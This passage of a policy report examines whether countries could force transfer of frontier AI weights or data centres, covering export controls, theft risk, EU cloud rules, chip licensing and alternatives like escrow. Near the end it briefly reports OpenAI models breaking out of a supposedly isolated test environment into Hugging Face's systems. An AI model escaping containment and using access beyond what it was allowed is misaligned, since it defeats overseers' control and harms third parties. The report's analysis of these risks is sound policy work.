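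Lawyers questioned whether the June letter was valid. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. Mondaq reports that one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside.

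A transfer of weights would give the government a stronger case, because a foreign company would receive the weights themselves. The June letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, so even if Anthropic had already placed its weights with a subsidiary in the host country, the subsidiary would still have needed an American licence to pass them to a local buyer. China's draft controls would have a similar effect on its largest models.

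### More holders, more chances of theft

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They described five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, and the highest might stop the most capable governments. They thought no AI company could yet reach the highest level without help from national security agencies. They recommended keeping copies in a small number of closely watched systems and letting fewer people access them, but a transfer would put the weights on more systems and give more people access.

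Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of having its newest weights stolen. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 40%. If a second company with equally good security also receives each new model, and the risks are independent, the chance rises to 64%. If the second company has a yearly risk of 10% because it is new to this work, the chance is 79%. Unlike a stolen machine, stolen weights can't be recovered, because the thief can make more copies.

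Some protections against theft would also get in the way of the transfer. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. With a limit of ten megabits per second, two terabytes would take more than 18 days to copy, long enough for someone to notice a theft. To deliver the weights, the developer would have to open a faster route or carry them out on drives, and thieves could try to use the same route.

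The risk of theft would fall as a model aged, because would-be thieves could get nearly the same capability for free. A host country could therefore make a transfer safer by waiting, but by the time the weights were safe to hand over, they would have lost most of the advantage that made the country want them.

### Governments that act on their own laboratories

A government could more easily order foreign investors out of domestic AI companies. China moved in this direction shortly before the Manus order, when it barred companies including ByteDance and Moonshot from taking American money without approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Meta Backlash Renders Manus Model 'Officially Dead'* (2026). The United States could in principle use its own review powers to force a foreign shareholder in an American laboratory to sell. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in TikTok's American venture, has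 also invested in OpenAI.

An order for a foreign investor to sell its stake in a domestic AI laboratory could follow an ordinary timetable for selling shares. The weights, engineers and servers would stay where they were, so nobody would have to hand over a copy of the weights or prove that they had deleted one. The investor's home country would have no technology to withhold and could only retaliate in other ways. The government would gain protection against foreign influence over the laboratory, but it wouldn't obtain any model that wasn't already in the country. The method is therefore useful mainly to the United States and China, and doesn't help a host country that depends on their models.

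## Could control of AI compute be transferred on a schedule?

A data centre suits a timed transfer much better than model weights do, because it can't leave the country, an appraiser can value it, and the old owner can't keep a copy. But its chips last only a few years, and the US government controls exports of most of the chips that could replace them. A host country could therefore take over a data centre on schedule and later be unable to replace its chips, leaving it with only the building and its electricity supply.

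### What stays in place

An AI data centre consists of a building, a power connection, cooling equipment and servers that hold the chips. The building and the power connection can last for decades. The connection can be especially valuable, because getting a new one takes years in many countries.

Officials can check the handover of a data centre by counting the servers on site. Nobody has to prove that the seller kept no copy, because a chip can't be in two companies' servers at once.

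The market for computing time makes valuation easier too. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour and are busy 70% of the time. They bring in about $123 million a year. An appraiser can subtract the running costs and discount the future profits, as when valuing a mine. A transfer can also happen in steps, because 30% of a data centre's servers can do roughly 30% of its work.

The owner can't withdraw the building the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, but it could ship the servers abroad before the deadline, so an order would need to forbid their removal. Tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic could leave even more easily by deleting their weights from the site within hours of hearing about a transfer. The new owners would then have the chips but no frontier model, although they could run a free model.

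### What still comes from abroad

A transferred site would continue to depend on foreign companies and governments for several things.

| What the site needs | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|
| Replacement chips | Capacity shrinks as the old chips fail or become too slow to compete |
| Software updates | The site keeps running for a while, but security flaws remain and new chips may not work |
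| Remote administration | Faults take longer to fix, and services that rely on the owner's central systems may fail |
| Export licences | Suppliers may not send chips or software even if they want to |

Large cloud companies manage sites in many countries remotely through shared systems, so a site that leaves the group needs its own version of those systems and engineers who can run them. Nexperia's dependence on its Chinese factories showed how quickly a company can lose production when one necessary step is in another country.

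### Amazon and Microsoft in China

China has made American cloud companies work through local ones. Microsoft explains in a white paper that cloud providers there need telecom permits, which are available only to locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment.

Amazon let a Chinese company, Beijing Sinnet, run its cloud service in China before selling it the hardware. Sinnet signed an operating agreement in August 2016, according to Pandaily's *Amazon Sells AWS China for 2 Billion Yuan Over Compliance Issues*. In November 2017 it agreed to buy the hardware for up to 2 billion yuan (about $301 million), according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017). The contract provided for a sale "in stages", according to Jiang's *Amazon Sells AWS Assets in China to Comply With Chinese Law* (2017).

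Some reports took the sale to mean that Amazon was leaving China. Amazon replied that it had sold only "certain physical infrastructure assets" and kept the intellectual property, according to AWSInsider (2017). Sinnet continued to offer a service based on Amazon's technology.

Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China* states that the Chinese company 21Vianet, not Microsoft, operates the service, using technology licensed from Microsoft. The Chinese version of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, is physically separate from the rest of Azure. Customers contract with 21Vianet, and the range of services differs from what Microsoft offers elsewhere.

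These deals transferred more operational control than Indonesia got at Grasberg, but Amazon and Microsoft kept the software and the research behind it. The Chinese operators also got no right to the next generation of hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and owning Amazon's servers from 2017 doesn't help Sinnet get newer ones.

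Amazon and Microsoft accepted these terms in return for access to a large market, and they could keep earning money from their technology. The deals therefore suggest that a cloud service can run under a local operator, but they provide less evidence that a host country could take one from an unwilling owner.

### French companies and American software

France reaches a similar result through a security certificate called SecNumCloud, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services that handle sensitive data. Under the 2022 version of its rules, a single shareholder based outside the EU can hold at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together can hold at most 39%. These shareholders can't have a veto either. An American company can't meet these limits with its own subsidiary, but it can license its software to a French company that meets them.

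Two French ventures follow this plan. Thales, a defence company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and received the certificate in December 2025. The telecom company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud software.

In both ventures, French companies control the operator and run the service from data centres in France. Google and Microsoft still write the software. If the US government stopped them from sending updates, the French operators could keep their services running for some time, but they would have to find and fix security flaws in very large programs that they didn't write. Both operators started as new companies, so neither Google nor Microsoft had to sell an existing European business.

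### The EU's four levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would use public purchasing to reduce dependence on foreign providers. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the market. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

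The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would not require anyone to sell a data centre. Each member state would assess which public services need protection from foreign influence and assign each service one of four "assurance levels". Public bodies would then buy cloud services that meet the assigned level. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria.

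| Level | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Some of the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The provider has a legal base and its equipment in the EU, and data stays there unless the customer decides otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service | Staff work in the EU, and the provider has a plan for replacing a foreign software supplier |
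| 3 | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country | Staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | No | No foreign company has effective control over the development of the software |

Levels 3 and 4 test ownership and control, while level 2 tests whether a foreign owner could misuse its position. At level 2, for example, a provider must show that its foreign parent can't make it enforce another country's sanctions. Even level 1 excludes a provider if its parent's home country requires companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China introduced such a requirement in 2021.

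Besides checking the share register, the auditors would trace the ultimate owners, check who appoints the board and find out whether any shareholder can block strategic decisions. They would also consider influence through commercial links. An audit like this would have found that Freeport controlled Grasberg despite Indonesia's 51% stake.

A company like S3NS could probably reach level 3, since its owner is French and level 3 allows foreign software with safeguards. It would have trouble at level 4 because Google controls the software's development. The criteria don't cover hardware at any level, so a provider could earn the highest rating while depending entirely on American chips, even though a US export ban could stop it from replacing them.

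In their critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future argue that the Act would largely preserve the present market. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, because only services that help to preserve public order could require a higher level. The large American providers would still qualify for level 2.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) that levels 3 and 4 would close the market to foreign companies. It says that neither the EU nor any major technology-producing country meets the test for recognition at level 3.

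Under the Act, as under the Andean investment code, a foreign company that keeps full ownership can stay in the market but loses a commercial advantage. To qualify for level 3 contracts, an American provider could sell control of a European subsidiary or license its software to a local company. It could also give up those contracts, which may well be the cheapest choice if only a small share of public services requires level 3.

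Two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on the Act on 11 November. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they would keep the four levels but want common standards and accredited auditors throughout the EU. They fear that the Commission's version would allow "label shopping", in which providers look for the country that will most easily give them the best rating. The committee is provisionally due to vote in mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament in April. Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a text.

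### Two estimates of the cost

The Commission puts the Act's cost at up to €18 billion. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank, puts it at €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA's European branch paid for the ECIPE research.

ECIPE counts €33.3 billion in direct costs to public budgets and up to €80 billion in costs to the private sector. It attributes 69% of the total to redesigning software and rewriting code. This is a real expense, because an application built around Amazon's database or AI services may not work on another company's cloud. It would also arise if whoever took over a data centre replaced the old owner's software.

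The size of the private cost is more doubtful. The Act mainly covers public purchasing, though Article 31 would let the Commission extend the restrictions to private companies in sectors such as banking, energy and healthcare. Many of the private costs would presumably arise only if the Commission used that power, although CCIA calls them "inevitable". Some companies would have rewritten part of their software within ten years anyway. These are reasons to treat €115 billion as a high estimate. The Commission's figure may be too low if, as ECIPE says, it omits the cost of rewriting code.

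Spending under existing contracts is far smaller. In April 2026 the Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to supply EU institutions with sovereign cloud services, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*.

### The American objection

In a cable on 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities seek data from US technology companies even if they store it abroad. Reuters saw the cable, which Hindustan Times describes in *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech*. Rubio named SecNumCloud and the proposed EU Act as policies that could shut American companies out of government contracts. He asked diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments before 19 December.

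Rubio argued that foreign governments misunderstand the law. He said requests for data go through the Justice Department and the courts, whereas companies in China have no effective right of appeal. The Commission replied that its proposal balances European sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

Legal safeguards don't fully address the European concern, because a request can follow every American rule and still cover data that a European government wants to keep private. The CLOUD Act applies to data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever the provider keeps it. Moving servers to Europe therefore doesn't remove the risk, and selling 51% of a data centre might not either if an American minority owner still ran it. A local operator without American ties would offer better protection, especially if only its customers held the encryption keys.

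The United States has objected strongly to rules that only reserve some contracts for European providers. It would probably object much more strongly to an order to sell American data centres.

### Kyndryl and Solvinity

The Netherlands blocked an American purchase of a Dutch cloud provider before it had to consider a forced sale. In November 2025 Kyndryl, an IBM spin-off, agreed to buy the provider, Solvinity, for about €100 million. Solvinity runs the infrastructure for DigiD, the login system that more than 16 million people use for tax, pension and medical services.

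The Dutch government prohibited Kyndryl's purchase of Solvinity in May 2026 under a law on undesirable control of telecommunications companies. It was the first American acquisition that the Dutch screening bureau had blocked since opening in 2020, according to CNA's *Dutch block US takeover of Solvinity as against public interest*. The minister, Willemijn Aerdts, said the law treats all foreign investors alike and did not publish detailed reasons. Critics had feared that American authorities could demand data or make Kyndryl disable the service. There is no public evidence that they had tried to get DigiD data.

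Aerdts upheld the ban in October after reviewing Kyndryl's objections. Kyndryl said that it would respect the outcome and that the deal could not go ahead, according to Cybernews' *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl’s Solvinity acquisition*.

Blocking the deal kept Solvinity's staff, servers and software together, whereas a later order to sell would have required separating them from Kyndryl's. In May a Dutch judge refused to end the DigiD contract early, finding that even changing supplier would take six to eight months to do responsibly, according to Techzine's *The Netherlands blocks Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity*. The government is keeping Solvinity's contract until August 2028 while it prepares a replacement.

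The ban may still have cost Solvinity's owners money. A Dutch bidder had offered slightly less than Kyndryl, and any future bidder knows that an American company is unlikely to get approval. The effect is similar to that of a transfer law that excludes foreign buyers, except that the owners can keep the company if they don't like the price.

### Chips that wear out before the handover

Suppose an American company opens a data centre abroad in year 0. The building and power connection cost $1 billion and last 25 years. A full set of chips costs $3 billion, lasts five years and earns $1 billion a year after running costs. The host country requires the company to transfer 51% of the business to local owners at the end of year 10.

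The owner replaces the first set of chips at the end of year five and earns five full years of income from the second. Local owners take their majority just as the second set wears out. At book value, the building and power connection are worth $600 million, so the 51% stake costs $306 million. A third set of chips costs another $3 billion, and the local owners' share is $1.53 billion, five times what they paid for the stake.

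The foreign owner has no reason to pay the full cost of replacing the second set. At a discount rate of 10%, the income from a new set is worth $3.79 billion. The owner would receive 49% of that, or $1.86 billion, for spending $3 billion. It would be willing to pay 49% of the cost if the local owners paid the rest. If they couldn't, the site would stand largely empty until someone lent them the money.

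An earlier deadline could give the local owners chips that still work, but it might stop the foreign owner from buying the second set. The table applies the investment formula above to that purchase, assuming the foreign owner receives nothing for the chips at the transfer.

| Transfer at the end of | Value of the second set to the owner | Does the owner buy it? | Life left in the chips at transfer |
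|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | $2.32 billion | No | No new chips |
| Year 7 | $2.74 billion | No | No new chips |
| Year 8 | $3.13 billion | Yes | Two years |
| Year 9 | $3.47 billion | Yes | One year |
| Year 10 | $3.79 billion | Yes | None |

The same problem affects repairs under the ten-year deadline. If a $3 million group of servers fails at the end of year eight, a replacement that earns $1 million a year is worth only $2.74 million to the owner. Unless the owner can buy cheaper used chips, it leaves the space empty, and the site loses capacity before the handover.

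A promise to pay for the chips' remaining life would solve much of this. If the transfer came in year seven and the local owners paid 51% of the unused cost, the second set of chips would be worth about $3.5 billion to the foreign owner, so the owner would buy it. But the local owners would need another $918 million. The government could instead require a minimum amount of working compute at the handover, but the foreign owner could meet that target with old chips that use a lot of electricity.

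Real chips don't all fail after exactly five years. If they lasted seven years, the owner would buy the second set in year seven, and those chips would have four years left at the transfer. The timing of the transfer within the replacement cycle therefore matters as much as the total notice. Income from chips also tends to fall as faster ones appear. Compared with the steady income in this example, that decline would make the owner more willing to buy chips shortly before a transfer, because the owner would collect the income from their best years. Falling income would also leave less for the local owners.

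### American licences for the next set

Even local owners with enough money may not be able to buy the third set of chips, because a host country would have to plan its transfer ten years ahead and the American rules can change within a week. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released new rules on advanced chips in foreign data centres, and they took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and comment.

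Under one part of the rules, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a very small part of a large AI data centre's capacity.

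National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts serving such customers above the limit, its operator needs a licence even for chips it has already installed. New local owners would therefore need American permission to fill a site by renting it to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and may face restrictions on future chip supplies if they don't get one.

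The other part depends more directly on ownership. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks they are more likely to be diverted, now requires a licence. The requirement doesn't apply if the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the parties file monthly reports.

Suppose the site in the example is in Indonesia and the government extends its 51% rule from mines to data centres. While the company is American-owned, it can import chips without this licence. After year ten, its ultimate parent would probably be Indonesian, and it would lose the exemption just when it needed the third set. BIS would decide licence applications case by case, based on American security and foreign policy, and would be unlikely to favour a company that Indonesia had just forced out of American ownership.

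The form of the sale may also matter. The licence requirement covers transfers within a country, so selling the servers themselves to a local company could need permission immediately. Selling shares leaves the servers with the same company, so it may not need permission until the company orders new servers. Buying chips made outside the United States wouldn't necessarily avoid the requirement, because American controls also cover many foreign-made chips that rely on US technology.

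Who the buyer is matters in every country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirms that a company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if the company itself is outside China. It lets genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice", but doesn't guarantee that they can get new ones.

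The new rules could change or fail in court. As with the June letter to Anthropic, it isn't clear that the government has power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had supported a bill to grant that power. But if the government lost in court on remote access, it would still have the power to license the chips themselves, which matters most to a site waiting for replacements.

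A host country could try to secure a licence for several sets of chips before ordering the transfer, or make the transfer conditional on getting one. The second approach is safer for the local buyers, but it would effectively give the US government a veto over the date.

### Campus contracts in the Gulf and Asia

The full contracts for the large AI campuses in the Gulf and Asia are generally confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether they require a later transfer to local owners. Public announcements describe the partners and planned capacity but seldom cover what happens when an agreement ends. The end date of a land lease or power contract could have much the same effect as reversion, even if it isn't labeled a transfer clause.

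In the United Arab Emirates, local ownership has often come before local operation. The partners in the Stargate UAE data centre in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A rule requiring 51% local ownership would therefore add little. To gain more control, the Emirates would need to set a date for local engineers to take over the operation.

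The chip licences would still have to be dealt with. The United States presumes that it will approve most transfers of advanced chips to the Emirates, and it exempts certain approved users from needing a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the approved list. A new operator would have to join that list or apply for licences, so the Emirates would need American cooperation even to change who runs a data centre that an Emirati company built.

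## Other ways to secure national control, and the case for and against transfer

A government can get some control over a foreign AI system without changing who owns it. It can hold a veto over certain decisions, approve directors, sign a contract for access or keep a copy of a model in reserve. Most of these measures cost much less than a transfer, but none protects against everything a government might fear.

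### Vetoes and approved directors

The best-known recent golden share is in U.S. Steel. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company in return for a golden share with no financial value. According to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the government appoints one director and can veto plant closures, moving the headquarters, transferring jobs abroad and cutting the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest. These rights never expire. Trump or someone he chooses exercises them while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over afterward, according to PublicSource.

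The government soon used the veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, which would have eliminated 800 jobs. The government blocked the closure, and the company complied.

A golden share in a foreign AI developer's local subsidiary could similarly stop the developer from closing a data centre or shipping the servers abroad. But a veto can't make the parent supply its next model, and it wouldn't affect a service that runs from another country. The company also has to consent. Nippon agreed because it needed approval for a purchase, but a developer that already sells its service in the host country has less reason to do so.

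Approved directors or trustees can make decisions as well as block them. In the United States, a foreign-owned defence contractor can keep its classified work by signing a proxy agreement, under which American citizens approved by the government vote the owner's shares, while the owner still receives the profits. In 2022 Germany made its network regulator the trustee of Rosneft's German subsidiaries, though the Russian company still owned them.

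Trustees are most useful when the staff and equipment are in the host country. If a local subsidiary only resells access to a model that runs abroad, its trustees control little more than a sales office. Nexperia's court-appointed managers had a similar problem with the company's factories in China.

### Promises of continued access

A contract can cover things that a veto can't, such as prices and new models, but the foreign company still holds the weights, does the research and runs the system.

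In 2025 Microsoft promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services, in court if necessary, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. Amazon has made a similar promise. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) observes that by promising to contest such orders, the two companies implicitly admit that the American government can still issue them.

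The American order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 exposed the same weakness. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the withdrawal was required by law and beyond Anthropic's control. It recommends that governments negotiate with each other for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Chatham House recommends that countries offer AI companies specialised capabilities in exchange for long-term access.

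Some governments are already negotiating with AI companies. At the start of July, the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

Making such promises credible is harder. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, says that many countries don't currently see the United States as a reliable long-term partner. It adds that without trust, assurances matter less than what each side could do to the other.

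In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht suggests a separate remedy for each of three risks. If a supplier raises its prices, customers should be able to switch to another. If suppliers ration their service because chips are scarce, it helps to buy from several providers in different countries. He recommends preparing for a complete cut-off with secure domestic computers for national security work, plus a slightly weaker model developed by a close ally.

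### Copies held in reserve

With escrow, a third party holds the weights and releases them if a stated event occurs, such as a week-long shutdown ordered by a foreign government. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer doing this for a government. The closest example is Microsoft's promise to store backup copies of its cloud code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court makes Microsoft suspend its services.

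Escrow of weights would be hardest to carry out just when the host country needed it. A dispute with the developer's home country would probably trigger the release, and that country could forbid it. The third party and the stored copy would therefore have to be out of the home country's reach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses escrow of money and computing resources between states, warns that a powerful country might take its deposit back. A developer that still has its weights would not need to recover them, but its government could have the stored copy destroyed.

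The copy would also go out of date. If the developer deposited a new version every six months, the stored copy would be three months old on average when a shutdown came.

A licensed copy avoids the problem of release because it is already running on the customer's hardware. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to *The classified frontier* (2026). The laboratory's Venado supercomputer is not connected to outside networks.

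Los Alamos belongs to OpenAI's home government, so the case doesn't show that the United States would allow a foreign state the same arrangement. Google, however, offers its Gemini models on disconnected hardware abroad, and early customers included Singaporean government agencies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes passing weights securely to a licensed organisation in each allied country.

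A licensed copy keeps working after a shutdown if it doesn't need regular permission from the developer. The developer still owns the model, sets the conditions of use and decides whether to supply the next version.

### Open models and shared facilities

A country can already download some strong models without anyone's permission. ORF Middle East reports that DeepSeek published its V4 models in April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

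The main expense is running the models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open or licensed models for a country's government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

Access to future open models is less certain. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best weights, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, since hosting services can also close.

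Countries can also share the cost of computers or a developer. EuroHPC, which the EU runs with its member states and other countries, already operates shared supercomputers. The EU plans four or five larger sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, but it will still import the chips. Uppsala University (2026) argues that a partnership that developed its own models would guarantee its members access to the models and give members influence over how the partnership trained and controlled them.

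Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a jointly owned frontier laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for roughly 3 million AI chips and the data centres to house them. Another $65 billion would go to staff, and $80 billion to measures such as energy subsidies to keep voters and local industries from turning against the project. Leicht stresses that these figures are rough guesses.

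The table compares these measures with a timed transfer of one model's weights. The comparison assumes that the foreign developer cooperates when it signs the agreement but may later come under pressure from its government.

| Measure | Shutdown | Espionage | Price pressure | Loss of newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share in a local subsidiary | Protects local sites only | Little help | Little help | No help |
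| Approved directors or trustees | Protect local sites only | Good protection for local data | Some help | No help |
| Access contract | Weak against the home government | Depends on the terms | Good until it expires | Good until it expires |
| Weights in escrow | Good if the release works | Little help before release | Little help | Covers deposited versions only |
| Licensed local copy | Good for the installed version | Good if disconnected | Good until renewal | No help without a new licence |
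| Open-weight model | Good | Good if run locally | Good | Depends on what developers publish |
| Jointly owned facility with its own models | Good | Good if well guarded | Good, but members pay the costs | Depends on keeping up |
| Timed transfer of one set of weights | Good if finished before a dispute | Good if run locally | Some help | No help |

A country that combines an access contract with a stored open model gets most of the protection that a transfer would give, and it can use newer models as long as relations stay good. But it has no guaranteed copy of a frontier model during a dispute.

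### The case for transfer

People who argue for AI sovereignty generally want their countries to build or share models, not take them from foreign developers. Still, a government that ordered a transfer would probably use their arguments.

Their main argument is that it's dangerous to depend on a system that someone else can switch off. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* quotes Politico, which described the June shutdown as the use of a "kill switch". It also quotes a prominent French far-right leader, who said that countries without their own models "will always depend… on the choices of other powers".

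The shutdown is strong evidence that a government can cut off foreign users, but there is less evidence that it did much harm. Although some businesses had to stop work partway through a task, Fable 5 had been public for barely a week, and few institutions depended on it, as the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out. Dan Shipper, whose team used Fable for nearly all its coding, described switching to OpenAI's Codex within hours, according to Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*. Losing a model that hospitals had used for years would presumably be much worse.

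Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though many European countries were American allies. This is only an analogy, and it supports building an alternative more than requiring a transfer, since nobody tried to take over the GPS satellites.

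Another argument is that control over AI would give a country bargaining power. Stanford FSI says sovereignty may increasingly work as "a deterrent against being cut off". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws lessons from the struggle for sovereign oil, but the analogy is weak for a transfer order because the Gulf governments already had oil under their land, while most countries that want frontier AI can offer only customers, minerals, energy or data. Stanford FSI warns that such leverage may work only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere.

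Advocates also want AI companies to answer to local law. ORF Middle East makes this point about Anthropic's April 2026 decision to limit access to Mythos. Foreign institutions could not compel the company to give them what their regulators thought their financial systems needed. Ownership is not the only way to enforce rules, however. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that countries without a frontier developer can still influence how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Local law can restrict a model's use fairly well, but it can't easily make a foreign company supply one.

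### The case against transfer

The most immediate objection to a transfer is that developers might leave, as IBM left India, and local businesses would lose tools they prefer. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses currently put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Supporters of a transfer can reply that American AI companies have more to lose than IBM did, because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

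Retaliation is also well documented, most clearly in China's export ban on Nexperia's chips. Leicht expects the United States to put pressure on its allies through chips, trade and security cooperation even if they only build their own frontier laboratory. He suggests the allies could threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. He calls this a highly risky bet, and nobody has tried it.

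Home governments may resist transfer orders more strongly as they take closer control of their laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, a separate state project and a public-private partnership as options for the United States, but does not specify how each would work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says the government might achieve a similar result without formal nationalisation by using the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts. Leicht thinks "soft nationalisation" through government shareholdings and close ties to intelligence agencies is likely. If the American government owned part of a laboratory, an order to hand over its weights would affect state property as well as a private company.

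A transfer would also give more people access to a dangerous model. Each new holder could misuse the model or have it stolen. Supporters of transfer can answer that capable open models are already available to everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models without other safeguards moves the risk to where it is harder to see and makes poorer countries more dependent.

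Tests from July 2026 suggest that whether a transfer would spread new hacking abilities depends on the model. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre CAISI gave the open model Kimi K3 and leading closed models 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice, for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the best closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, but a new owner of the weights could do that too. Transferring one of those closed models would therefore have spread abilities that open models didn't yet have, although the gap may not last.

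Critics also worry that the new owner would lose the developer's safety staff. Even experienced developers make serious mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it thought was isolated, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A less experienced owner would probably make more such mistakes, but no frontier model has been transferred, so this is untested. Woodward and Rogoyski say that any organisation can learn to contain AI systems on its own computers without owning a frontier model. That supports the view that a new owner could learn to do so, though probably not by the handover.

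The last objection is that transfer would make international limits on AI harder to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that rules for frontier AI can now focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. If ten countries each received a frontier model, many more parties would have to agree to any limits. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) warns that frontier AI may not stay concentrated enough to govern for long.

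The supplier counts are evidence, but the claim that fewer holders would agree on strict limits rests largely on an analogy with nuclear weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that published weights are more like encryption, which spread despite American export controls in the 1990s. Concentration also leaves most countries with little influence over the rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) says that states without their own frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependency and weakness". A jointly owned laboratory might be a compromise, since it would add one party to the negotiations instead of ten.

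### Building applications instead

Many analysts think most countries should not try to own frontier models. Leicht argues that middle-sized powers should import the best models and focus on using them well. The Asset similarly recommends combining several frontier systems with national data. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded in January 2026 that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI.

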